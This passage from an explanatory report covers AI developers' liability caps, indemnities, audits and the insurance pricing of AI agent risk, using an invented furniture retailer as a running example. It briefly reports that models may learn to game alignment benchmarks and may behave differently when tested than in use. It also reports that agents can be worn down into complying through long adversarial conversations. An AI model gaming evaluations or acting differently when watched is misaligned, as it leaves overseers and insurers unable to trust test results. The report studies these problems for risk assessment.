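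For ordinary mistakes, the disclaimer matters more than the cap. Larkfield's 100 bad cases a year cost $500,000, well below the cap, but Larkfield pays for them itself because the developer never promised that the answers would be right.

### Why copyright and not behaviour

A developer chooses its training data, so it controls much of the copyright risk, while its customers control very little. Most of the exclusions in the developer's indemnity apply when a customer takes control of part of that risk by, for example, editing the output, submitting a photograph it has no right to use or ignoring a filter. The indemnity does not cover that part.

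The developer can also estimate copyright losses more easily than losses from wrong answers. It has, or could have, a record of what it trained on, and US law sets a range of damages for each infringed work. That range is wide, but the harm from a wrong answer is even less predictable because it depends on what the customer does with the answer. An invented weight limit for a piece of furniture does no harm in a short story, but it costs $200,000 if a shopper relies on it and ends up in hospital. The developer receives about $2 either way, and may not know that the customer sells furniture.

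A copyright indemnity may also cost a developer less than it appears to. The largest suits so far have targeted developers directly, so a developer has to defend its use of training data whether or not it indemnifies its customers. If it also controls its customers' defence, it can keep their lawyers from conceding a point it wants to fight. Google Cloud automatically includes both of its indemnities in its public terms, which spares it many separate negotiations.

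Buyers can also learn something about a model's quality from its developer's promises, without testing the model. Suppose a developer charged $2 per case and agreed to pay $5,000 for every bad one. With one bad case in 10,000, the promise would cost it an average of 50 cents per case, which the fee would cover. A competitor with one bad case in 1,000 would pay an average of $5 per case and lose money at the same fee, so it could not match the offer for long.

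Even a developer that believes its models are the most reliable may not make such a promise, because the cost of an error also depends on the customer. If the developer promised to pay for errors, Larkfield might let the agent approve refunds of $20,000 without a human check, which is moral hazard. The promise would also attract the customers with the most dangerous uses, which is adverse selection. A developer that offered everyone the same price and promise could therefore lose money even with a very good model. This makes the lack of a promise only weak evidence of poor quality, especially when no competitor offers one either.

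### Who can bargain and who can bear the loss

The strongest argument for caps is that one defect can cause losses for many customers at once. If the developer had 1,000 customers like Larkfield and the same defect hit all of them, their losses would reach $50 billion. With a 12-month cap, the developer could owe them the $2 billion it would earn from them in a year, which would hurt but might be survivable. Without a cap, it would probably go bankrupt and leave most of them unpaid anyway.

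Caps also keep prices down. A developer that promised to cover every loss would have to raise Larkfield's $2 million annual bill by at least $500,000, or 25%, and by more to compensate for the risk of simultaneous losses. A customer that uses the model only to draft advertisements has no reason to pay for that protection. These limits predate AI developers, and ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability* finds similar clauses on 287 of the 352 platforms it compares.

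But someone still has to bear the remaining $48 million. Larkfield could not have found the defect before release, because only the developer had the means to examine the new version. Larkfield also has fewer ways to absorb a loss than a company with thousands of customers. The developer pays at most 4% of the cost of a defect that only it could have prevented. It would also lose business and reputation, which may worry it more than the $2 million, but a customer cannot claim those losses as compensation.

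Larkfield has little chance of negotiating better terms, because its fees would be about 0.004% of Anthropic's revenue at its second-quarter 2026 rate. Anthropic allows changes to its standard terms if both sides sign them, so a large bank can ask for a higher cap, a guaranteed service level or an audit right. The published terms are therefore a starting point for negotiation and may be a poor guide to what the largest customers get. A small customer can leave, but three developers supply most business deployments, so it may find much the same cap elsewhere.

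The spread of copyright indemnities in 2023 suggests that competition can improve terms even for customers too small to negotiate. Customers feared copyright claims, one seller offered to cover them, and competitors did the same within months. Promises about how a model will behave would be harder for competitors to match, because they cost more and depend on how each customer uses the model.

Enforcing a contract can be difficult for a small business too. Anthropic requires disputes to go to a private arbitrator instead of a court and does not allow class actions. A British shop signs with Anthropic's Irish company and would have to arbitrate in Dublin, which might cost more than a modest loss. Arbitration is also usually confidential, so insurers and other customers learn little about how often models fail or who pays for the losses.

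Individual users have still less protection. OpenAI caps its liability to them at $100 or their last 12 months of payments, whichever is more, according to ConductAtlas. A subscriber who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240 under that clause. If a user sues over a serious injury, the court may refuse to apply the cap.

### Other ways to share the loss

Under a performance warranty, the developer would promise a measurable result instead of perfection. It might promise no more than 150 errors in Larkfield's million cases and pay $5,000 for each one above that. If the new version made 250 errors, Larkfield would receive $500,000, well within the existing cap. The threshold has to allow for chance, because a model with a true average of 100 errors a year would exceed 100 in nearly half of all years.

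Such a warranty works best for narrow tasks where both sides can agree on what counts as an error. Larkfield could check a sample of weight limits against its catalogue, but would find it harder to score whether the agent had given a grieving customer good advice. Larkfield would also have to keep the agent's task the same, or the developer could blame any errors on the change. A few insurers sell cover for these warranties, which lets a small AI company offer one that its own finances could not support.

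Outcome-based pricing charges the customer only when the agent succeeds. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, introduced its Fin agent in 2023 at 99 cents for each query the agent resolved. This gives the seller a reason to measure and reduce failures, but waiving the fee does very little to offset the customer's larger losses. If Larkfield paid nothing for its 100 bad cases, it would save $200 in fees and still bear $500,000 in costs. The seller may also count a confident wrong answer as a success until the harm appears, such as when a bed collapses.

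For rare, large losses, the developer could raise the cap for a particular danger, such as leaked customer data, and leave the ordinary cap on everything else. It could also set a shared cap, a single sum for all customers hit by the same defect. Suppose a developer set aside $1 billion for each event. If 20 customers lost $50 million each, it could pay all of them in full. If 1,000 customers lost that much, each would get $1 million, less than Larkfield could receive under its present cap. A shared cap therefore works well for isolated failures but protects customers poorly when a defect hits many of them at once, which is the event they are least able to insure against elsewhere. A developer could fix this by promising each customer the larger of its share and its last 12 months of fees, but the developer's maximum payout per event would then rise to $2 billion.

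### People who never signed

These arrangements cannot take away the rights of anyone who did not agree to them. The shopper whose bunk bed collapsed can sue the developer for the full $200,000, regardless of any cap Larkfield accepted. The shopper still has to prove the claim, but the developer cannot use its contract with Larkfield as a defence.

The contract can still determine who ultimately pays. Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI's business customers had to indemnify it against outsiders' claims related to the applications they built. If Larkfield's contract had the same clause, the developer could pay the shopper and then recover the money from Larkfield. Larkfield might object that the model was at fault, not its application, and an arbitrator would have to decide. The cap would not protect Larkfield, because OpenAI's agreement exempted both parties' indemnities from it. Anthropic asks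 its customers for a narrower indemnity, which mainly covers claims over the data they submit and over uses that break Anthropic's rules.

A right to recover losses from Larkfield is useful only while Larkfield can pay. After a $50 million loss it might well be bankrupt, and shoppers with unpaid claims would have a strong reason to pursue the developer instead. The developer's insurer therefore can't treat a $2 million cap on Larkfield's claims under the contract as the most the developer could lose when Larkfield's agent fails.

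## Checking how a model behaves before staking money on it

An insurer covering a developer or Larkfield needs to know how often the model will fail and how much each failure will cost. An investor wants much the same information, as does a business choosing between two agents. The developer can't fully answer these questions, but it knows far more than the others because it has its own test results, customer complaints and records of failures that never reached the news. Larkfield also knows things its insurer doesn't, such as whether its agent can issue a refund without a human's approval and whether anyone reads the logs.

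### What ignorance costs an insurer

Suppose 100 businesses want insurance for their AI agents. Fifty are careful and expect to lose $200,000 a year each. The other 50 are careless and expect to lose $800,000 each. An insurer that cannot tell them apart has to charge each business at least the average, $500,000, to cover claims. But a careful business will pay at most 50% more than its expected loss, or $300,000, so all 50 careful businesses leave. The insurer then has only careless customers and must raise the premium to at least $800,000.

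This is the same adverse selection that drove people with good teeth out of dental insurance. Fifty businesses go without cover, even though nobody has behaved foolishly. Each would have paid $300,000 for cover that would have cost the insurer $200,000 to provide.

Now suppose an audit costing $50,000 can reliably identify the careful businesses. A careful business pays $50,000 for the audit and $200,000 for the premium. The total of $250,000 is less than the most it will pay, so it buys insurance again. The careless businesses still pay $800,000.

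The audit has to be very accurate for this to work. Suppose all 100 businesses take it and it wrongly passes 10 of the 50 careless ones. The 60 businesses that pass will lose a total of $18 million a year, so the insurer must charge each of them $300,000. With the audit fee, a careful business would pay $350,000, so it leaves again. An audit that catches 80% of careless businesses therefore doesn't restore this market. With these figures, the audit would have to pass no more than about one careless business in 11 to do so.

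The audit also has to be cheap, and its results have to stay valid for a long time. Two audits a year would bring a careful business to its $300,000 limit, and a third would drive it away. A business a tenth of the size, with expected losses of $20,000, could not afford even one.

### Questionnaires, certificates and tests

Outsiders can check an AI system in six main ways, listed here roughly in order of depth.

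| Method | Who does the work | What they examine | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The applicant | Its own policies and safeguards | A few hours of staff time |
| Governance certificate | An outside auditor | How the company manages AI | The auditor's fee and a lot of paperwork |
| Evaluation | The developer, the deployer or a testing firm | Performance on set tasks | Running and scoring thousands of cases |
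| Adversarial testing | Specialists playing the attacker | How badly the system can fail | Skilled labour, repeated as attacks change |
| Audit with inside access | Outside experts | Unreleased models, training, records and staff | Months of expert time and some risk of leaks |
| Continuous usage data | The developer or a cloud company | What the system does in daily use | Building the connection, then little per customer |

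Questionnaires are cheap but unreliable. Trout and colleagues note that policyholders often answer them incorrectly because they misunderstand the questions or misrepresent the facts. The answers also describe the company at only one point in the year. In one survey they cite, nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's of London (the people who decide whom to insure and on what terms) thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different businesses, and underwriters may have chosen to insure the better-managed ones, but the gap suggests that underwriters believe much of what policyholders tell them without checking it.

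One useful question for an underwriter is whether an agent follows a rule of thumb that allows it at most two of three powers: reading input from strangers, seeing private data, and communicating with outsiders or making important changes. Larkfield's agent has all three, because it reads shoppers' messages, can look up their orders and can issue refunds. An underwriter could learn that in a five-minute call, and could also find out whether the person in charge of the agent knows the rule.

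Governance certificates add an outside check, but mostly on how a company is run. To certify a company under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, an auditor looks for documented policies and tests. The standard requires reliability testing but sets no pass mark, and it does not mention hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). A company could therefore be certified even if its AI agent misquoted prices every day. The US government's AI Risk Management Framework lists hallucinations as a risk and recommends safeguards, but it is voluntary. Trout and colleagues compare this kind of check to asking whether a car has brakes, when a buyer would rather know its stopping distance.

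Evaluations come closer to measuring how a model will behave in use. A benchmark gives every model the same questions, so it is useful for comparing models but less useful for pricing the risk of a particular use. A performance evaluation tests the customer's own system on the work it will do. Larkfield's tester might write thousands of questions about beds and refunds, run them through the agent and compare the answers with the catalogue.

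Measuring rare errors takes a large test. Larkfield's agent goes wrong once in 10,000 cases. An agent with that error rate would get through a 10,000-case test without an error more than a third of the time, so a clean result would prove little. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 cases without an error. At the developer's price of $2 per case, running them would cost about $60,000, before the cost of scoring the answers. No test of the current version could measure the 1% annual chance of a $50 million leak, because that loss would come from a defect in a future version.

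Adversarial testing, or red teaming, is more useful for estimating the size of a loss than its frequency. Specialists might spend a week trying to make Larkfield's agent reveal another shopper's payment details. If they fail, the worst plausible loss is smaller, although a criminal may later find an attack they missed. Tests need to include long conversations, because an agent that refuses a request at first may comply by the tenth message. Most red teams also test one agent at a time, so they miss failures that arise only when several agents interact.

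Testing how models behave can reveal differences that a buyer would otherwise miss. Trout and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from several developers' models. The models were similar in capability and age, but the researchers extracted far more text from some than from others, apparently because the developers had built different safeguards. An insurer that priced copyright risk by capability alone would have charged about the same for all of them.

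### AIUC-1 and its first insured customer

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) has a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, that combines a certificate with tests. ElevenLabs' *What is AIUC-1?* describes 51 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. To limit hallucinations, for example, the standard calls for filters that check answers against source material and citations that users can follow. Outside testers also test each agent every quarter, and it must reach set scores. AIUC revises the standard every quarter too, whereas ISO 42001 will probably go about five years between revisions.

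ElevenLabs, an AI voice company valued at $11 billion, was the first to get insurance based on this certificate. The policy covers the actions of voice agents that its customers deploy, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. ElevenLabs gives the example of an agent that tells a customer something untrue. Covering this loss is an advance because developers' standard contracts usually leave it with the business that uses the model.

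Bridge Middle East reports that ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, an average of about 417 per category. The testers simulated attacks and failures, so the results don't directly predict how many calls will go wrong in a year. Even if all 417 tests in a category had been ordinary calls and the agent had passed every one, that would rule out only error rates above about 1 in 140. Testing on this scale can expose common weaknesses, but it can't show how often a rare one will appear across the more than 3 million agents on ElevenLabs' platform.

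AIUC-1 also contains no controls for the companies that supply the underlying model or the cloud computing, where correlated losses are most likely. A shop that relied on the certificate would learn a good deal about an agent's own safeguards, but little about whether the next version of the underlying model might cause every certified agent that uses it to fail at once. Human employees don't all change overnight, as agents can when their shared model is updated, so the two risks differ in this respect, even though Bridge Middle East reported that businesses could now insure voice agents "just like any human employee".

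### Audits from inside the developer

Only the developer can let outsiders examine that underlying model closely. AVERI, a nonprofit that OpenAI's former policy chief Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, wants these outside audits to become routine. It is a think tank and does not plan to sell audits to large companies. By its launch it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it needed to run for two years with 14 staff, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026).

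*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors use non-public information to check a developer's safety and security claims. The auditors would examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. They would assess the whole company, including models it uses only internally, because a sound model can still cause harm if the company is careless.

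The proposal also grades audits by how much confidence they justify. At level 1, the best that current practice achieves, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can assess mainly a particular system. At level 2, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as the next goal for the leading developers, auditors see more private information and assess the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Only at level 4 could auditors rule out serious deception by the company, so until then an insurer or investor who relies on an audit still has to allow for it.

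In September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators lasting access comparable to an employee's. This access lets evaluators watch a model develop during training and question staff directly. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would test Anthropic's models and safeguards, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

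A month later, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it had begun giving similar access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

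METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help competitors. METR disclosed this and listed the important kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where the gaps are, but have to trust METR's judgement about what is in them.

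An insurer would need more than that, and on different subjects. The pace of Anthropic's research matters a great deal for catastrophic risk, but knowing it won't help anyone estimate how often Larkfield's agent will misstate a weight limit. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to boards, executives and sometimes regulators, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else. An insurer with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake would presumably ask for the full report too, under a confidentiality agreement.

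Developers have some reason to be cautious about sharing confidential information with outside auditors. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later searched METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A similar attack on an auditor that held a developer's training secrets could be much more damaging.

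Continuous usage data would keep insurers informed after an audit ends. The developer or cloud company already records which version of a model a customer runs, whether the customer has switched off a safety filter, and how often the agent moves money or changes files. Trout and colleagues suggest sharing some of these records with insurers, much as some drivers let a device in their car report how they drive. Larkfield's insurer could then see that the agent's refunds had tripled since May and ask why. But the records would not show whether a shopper believed a wrong answer and bought the wrong bed. They also come from the developer, which may be reluctant to pass on signs that its model is at fault.

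### Can test scores replace records of losses?

Trout and colleagues argue that insurers should supplement past claims data with evaluation scores, because those claims come from older models. Their premium formula would use the failure rate in tests as a proxy for the frequency of claims. Test results would also be specific to Larkfield's agent, while most claims records would involve other companies' agents.

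Insurers have used inspections in this way before. In the United States, the Insurance Services Office scores each community's fire protection on a scale from 0 to 105.5, and property insurers charge less where the score is high. Nuclear insurers had very few accidents to learn from in the 1970s, but Trout and colleagues report that these insurers rated the risk with remarkable accuracy, and attribute this partly to inspections and specialist engineers. Both precedents involve equipment that changes slowly and engineers understand well, so they only partly support using test scores for AI.

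The direct evidence on AI is thin. Trout and colleagues cite an analysis by AIUC that compares an index of AI incidents with an index of AI use from 2023 to 2025. Incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew about 4.5-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years. Scores on published benchmarks of helpfulness and safety improved over the same period.

One would expect this if higher scores meant fewer losses, but also if users had learned which tasks to avoid. Trout and colleagues mention that second explanation and caution that the data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions. The comparison also covers the whole industry over time, whereas an insurer needs to know whether the better-scoring of two applicants will have fewer claims next year. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers would learn which evaluations best predict losses,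 among other things, during the first, labour-intensive stage of the market.

Expected losses can even rise when a model's score improves. Suppose a new model halves Larkfield's errors from 100 to 50 a year, so Larkfield lets the agent place orders with suppliers. That raises the average cost of an error from $5,000 to $20,000, and the expected annual loss doubles from $500,000 to $1 million. Something similar may already be happening across the industry. Trout and colleagues find that, with ability improving faster than reliability, the worst incidents have grown from an invented refund policy to alleged wrongful deaths. To predict losses, a score would have to account for the agent's job as well as its error rate.

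Developers may also train models, deliberately or not, to do well on the tests. Alignment benchmarks, for example, test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that when a model scores well on them, outsiders find it hard to tell whether this is because it is safe or because training taught it to game them. She is writing about the risk of humans losing control of AI, which she says there is no settled way to measure, but an insurer would face the same difficulty with any public benchmark. Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

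Insurers could largely settle whether scores predict losses by recording them when they sell policies and comparing them with later claims. For everyday errors, a year of data from a few dozen businesses might be enough. Large losses would take longer. Suppose an insurer covers 500 high-scoring businesses that each have a 0.5% annual chance of a large loss and 500 low-scoring ones that each have a 1.5% chance. It should expect two or three large losses a year in the first group and seven or eight in the second. Chance could easily obscure that difference in a single year, so the insurer would need about two years of claims to be reasonably sure of it. By then most of the businesses would have changed models several times. And if one defect caused most of the losses, the insurer would learn very little about whether scores predict losses.

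Frequent model changes also limit how long a result stays valid. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They suggest that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would periodically examine slow-changing matters such as governance, review each major release, and leave the rest to automated monitoring. A careful business that could afford only two $50,000 audits a year would need most of that checking to be automated and very cheap.

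### Auditors' independence and incentives

The value of an audit also depends on whether the auditor is willing to report bad news. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluations, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. If Accenture wrote a damning report, it could therefore lose a client and disrupt a tool its own staff depend on. Anthropic agrees that pooled or government money would be better, but says neither source exists yet.

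*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. The paper notes that some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, that METR shares a building with some of them, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. It argues that an accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR itself disclosed the social ties and the shared building. It also reported that Anthropic had redacted most of its best evidence, which a captured evaluator might have kept quiet, but it could not make Anthropic release that evidence.

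Such connections are common because the field is small. METR belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 organisations that publishes rules on evaluators' independence. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces shared staff and donors among the forum's members. One example is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and former chief operating officer, whom Trout and colleagues list as a co-author from AIUC. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the forum's rules overlook recent jobs and pending job offers at the company under review, and cannot stop an evaluator from softening its findings to be invited back. None of this shows that any particular finding is wrong, but an insurer can't easily tell whether a favourable report is due to the model's behaviour or the auditor's leniency.

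AVERI takes no cash from frontier developers but accepts free use of their models, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). Its donors include AIUC, which would gain business if insurers came to expect audits. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose such relationships, wait before moving between auditing and industry, and work under standard terms so developers cannot shop around for the most lenient auditor.

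No one reliably checks the auditors' competence either. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 500 firms in the United Kingdom sell AI assurance services, and report that few if any are accredited by the national body that vouches for testing and inspection firms. Brundage and colleagues want a programme to accredit frontier auditors, and an "auditor of auditors" that could disqualify bad ones, modelled on the board that oversees company auditors in the United States.

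CSIS and Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, favour independent verification organisations. As Trout and colleagues describe this model, the government would license private bodies to write their own standards and test AI products against them. Testing would be voluntary, but a company whose product passed would gain a legal presumption that it had met its duty of care. This presumption would give companies a strong reason to have their products tested and make their liability easier for insurers to estimate. Companies would also have a reason to pick the most lenient verifier, so the system would depend on the government noticing lax verifiers and revoking their licences. A shopper hurt by a certified agent would have a harder case to prove, which is in tension with Amodei's view that compliance should not protect a developer from lawsuits.

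Trout and colleagues would rely more on insurers, because insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk. In the example of the 100 businesses, an insurer that mistook a careless business for a careful one would collect $200,000 a year and pay out an average of $800,000. An auditor that made the same mistake would keep its $50,000 fee, though its reputation might suffer somewhat. Insurers also have a reason to avoid pointless requirements, which drive customers away.

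This argument holds for losses that the insurer would pay. An insurer has little reason to test for harm that its policy excludes, or for the part of a loss above the policy's limit, and those are often the losses that matter most to the public. Competition can also weaken the incentive, because insurers that are short of customers may relax their checks to win business, and the resulting claims may not arrive for years. The company that sets the test may also differ from the one that pays the claims. ElevenLabs credits unnamed "leading insurers" with providing its cover, so the value of the AIUC-1 certificate as a signal depends partly on how much of a loss AIUC itself would bear.

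## Pricing a risk that is new and can strike everyone at once

An insurer that trusts its test results still has to set a price. Suppose it accepts the figures for Larkfield, the invented furniture shop. Ordinary errors cost $500,000 a year. A defect in the shared model would cost $50 million and has a 1% chance of happening each year, so it also costs $500,000 a year on average. But an insurer with many customers like Larkfield has to charge about nine times as much to cover the defect, because it could hit all of them at once.

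### What a premium pays for

A premium has four parts:

> Premium = expected loss + cost of capital + expenses + charge for uncertainty

The expected loss is the average yearly claim. For a $300,000 house with a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down, it is $300.

Capital is the money an insurer keeps so that it can pay claims in a bad year. European Union and British rules require enough to survive all but the worst year in 200. An insurer of 100,000 such houses expects 100 fires in an average year and about 127 in a 1-in-200 year, so it needs roughly $8 million on top of the $30 million it expects to pay. Shareholders supply that money and want a higher return than the insurer earns by keeping it in safe bonds. If the bonds pay 4% and shareholders want 12%, policyholders have to make up the other 8%, which is about $6.50 per house a year.

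An insurer's expenses include selling the policy, inspecting the risk and settling claims. Insuring an AI agent also involves testing it, which can be a large expense when the customer is small.

The charge for uncertainty protects the insurer against mistakes in its estimates. Bad luck evens out across many policyholders, but a wrong estimate affects every policy. If the true chance of fire is 2 in 1,000 and the insurer assumed less, it has undercharged every customer, and selling more policies adds to its losses. Competition makes undercharging more likely. Suppose three insurers put the yearly chance of Larkfield's defect at 0.5%, 1% and 2%. The first will offer the lowest price and win the customer, but it is also the most likely to have guessed too low. A sensible insurer therefore adds something to its estimate. Fire insurers can add little because they have decades of records.

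### Berliner's test of insurability

Insurers use a standard checklist of nine criteria to decide whether they can cover a risk. Baruch Berliner set out the criteria in a 1982 book on the limits of insurability. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) applied them to generative AI in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, a report for the Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurers and reinsurers. The first five criteria in the table are actuarial, the next two concern the market, and the last two concern society.

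| Criterion | What an insurable risk needs | Assessment of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance, at a rate insurers can identify | Hard to judge where nobody has systematically validated the system |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case the insurer could survive | Faulty or malicious code could disrupt services across an economy |
| Average loss | A moderate cost per incident | Potentially high, for example from regulatory fines |
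| Loss frequency | Enough similar losses to estimate a rate | Too little data now, but probably enough in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry | A buyer who knows little more than the insurer | Insurers struggle to verify the risks or how businesses manage them |
| Adequate premiums | A price that covers the insurer's costs and that buyers can afford | Uncertainty raises prices, which smaller businesses may be unable to pay |
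| Acceptable limits | Enough cover to be useful | Insurers may hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Harmful or biased content may make some cover unacceptable |
| Legal permissibility | Cover that complies with the law | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

Jia and colleagues graded each criterion on a three-step scale, from minimal challenges to a violation of insurability under traditional models. They gave the worst grade only to actuarial criteria. In their summary, they single out the maximum possible loss, the average loss and information asymmetry. (CSIS's description of the assessment lists loss frequency instead of average loss.) Jia and colleagues stress that the grades are subjective and meant to start a discussion.

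Of these three problems, the maximum possible loss is the hardest to reduce, because it depends on how many policyholders a single event can hit. A high average loss need not rule out insurance. Insurers already cover airliners worth more than $100 million each, because airliners rarely crash together. Testing and monitoring can narrow the information gap, at a cost.

In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) condense Berliner's list of insurability criteria to six and make the independence of losses one of them, though Berliner's list has no separate entry for it. They conclude that the market's dependence on a few underlying models is the clearest new problem in insuring AI, and that most other AI risks resemble ones insurers already know. They cite Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who argued that insurers could absorb a very large AI loss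 at one company but could not readily price a developer's mistake that caused "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

### One defect and 1,000 customers

Suppose the insurer covers 1,000 businesses like Larkfield, all using the same model. It expects 100,000 ordinary errors a year, costing $500 million in total. If the errors are independent, the total cost will stay within about 0.6% of $500 million in 19 years out of 20. A 1-in-200 year would cost about $4 million more than average, so the capital held against ordinary errors costs each customer roughly $330 a year.

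The shared defect also costs an average of $500 million a year, but each year the insurer has a 1% chance of paying $50 billion and otherwise pays nothing. The insurer has to be able to cover that loss because it is likely to happen more often than once in 200 years. This requires almost $50 billion of capital, which at 8% costs nearly $4 billion a year, or about $4 million per customer.

The table shows the yearly premium per customer before expenses and the charge for uncertainty.

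| Cover for the shared defect | Expected cost of ordinary errors | Expected cost of the defect | Cost of capital | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, up to $50 million | $500,000 | $500,000 | About $4 million | About $5 million |
| Up to $5 million | $500,000 | $50,000 | About $400,000 | About $950,000 |
| None | $500,000 | $0 | About $330 | About $500,000 |

Full cover would cost Larkfield two and a half times the $2 million it pays for the model. Insuring more customers would not lower the price. With 10,000 customers, the defect would cause $500 billion in losses, and the capital charge would still be about $4 million per customer. Trout and colleagues argue that when one loss can dwarf the rest of an insurer's business, each new policy adds exposure to a catastrophe faster than it adds premium to pay for one.

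Correlation accounts for nearly all of the capital charge. If each customer had an independent 1% chance of a defect that causes a $50 million loss, the insurer would expect ten such losses in an average year and about 19 in a 1-in-200 year. Capital would then cost about $36,000 per customer.

A $5 million limit makes the policy affordable, but it leaves Larkfield to bear $45 million if the defect strikes. Nor does it make the policy better value, because with or without the limit, Larkfield pays about 9 cents a year for each dollar of cover against the defect and gets back an average of 1 cent. By comparison, the owner of the $300,000 house pays $400 and gets back an average of $300.

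Few businesses are likely to accept such a price. Jia and colleagues report a survey of 600 people involved in buying insurance for their companies. More than two thirds said they would pay at least 10% on top of their current insurance costs to add AI cover, a willingness that Jia and colleagues call surprisingly high and warn should be read cautiously. But if Larkfield spent $500,000 a year on insurance, even a 20% increase would bring in only $100,000.

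The insurer could instead exclude the defect and charge about $500,000. This would insure Larkfield only against its ordinary errors, the risk it least needs covered because it can already budget for them.

According to Trout and colleagues, insurers currently manage correlated AI losses by excluding large-scale failures at the developers of the underlying models and by keeping coverage limits in the tens of millions of dollars. Even the insurer in the example, which knows every probability exactly, would have good reason to do both.

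The example leaves out several things that would change the price:

- The insurer could put its premium income towards the $50 billion, which would cut the full premium to about $4.7 million.
- A global reinsurer could hold the same capital against model defects and hurricanes and so charge less, although a $50 billion claim would strain even the largest.
- The defect might not hit all 1,000 customers, or might cost some of them much less than $50 million.
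- The insurer may have the error rate wrong. If the true rate is 1 in 5,000, ordinary errors will cost $1 billion a year, and the narrow 0.6% range will have given it false confidence.

The capital required by the 1-in-200 standard can also drop sharply when the yearly chance of a loss falls below 0.5%. If the yearly chance of the defect were 0.4% instead of 1%, the insurer could meet the standard without holding any capital against the defect. The premium for full cover would fall to about $700,000, and the insurer would go bankrupt if the defect struck. A prudent insurer would also consider the average loss in its very worst years, but the price would still depend heavily on a small probability that nobody knows how to measure.

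### Why claims records go out of date

Insurers have traditionally learned how likely a new risk is by selling a little cover and waiting for claims. The first cyber policies, in the late 1990s, offered narrow protection with very low limits, and insurers expanded them as claims came in. Paul Lloyd of the insurer AIA, in a contribution to Jia and colleagues, expects AI cover to follow a similar path. Trout and colleagues doubt this will work, because AI models change faster than insurers can collect claims data on them.

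METR tracks how AI models improve by their time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year and about a thousandfold in three. An AI insurer with three years of claims, which would be a short record in fire insurance, would then have its oldest claims from models that could handle only tasks about a thousandth as long as current models can.

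The trend has itself changed. METR (2026) found that models' time horizons doubled around every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025, so an insurer relying on that trend would have expected about seven hours by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues found up to 27 hours, but the comparison is rough because they used a newer and harder set of tasks. The estimates are also imprecise. METR's upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its central estimate.

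Time horizons measure ability, not losses, but businesses tend to give more capable agents longer and riskier work. Claims from a 2025 agent that answered questions about delivery dates would do little to help an insurer estimate losses from a 2027 agent that negotiates with suppliers.

Claims records are also late and incomplete. Trout and colleagues point out that lawsuits can take years to resolve and that many end in private settlements. Some failures never lead to a claim because nobody notices them. For example, an agent can appear to work normally while producing plausible wrong answers.

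The cost of a loss changes more slowly than the frequency of losses. A broken hip costs about the same whether a chatbot or a salesperson misstated a bed's weight limit. Trout and colleagues likewise expect the legal risk from a chatbot that copies protected text to resemble the risk from an employee who does the same. Older claims, including those unrelated to AI, can therefore help an insurer estimate how much an error will cost, but they are much less useful for estimating how many errors will occur.

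### Pricing from test results

Trout and colleagues would fill the gap with test results, using a formula that they call schematic:

> Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation factor) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

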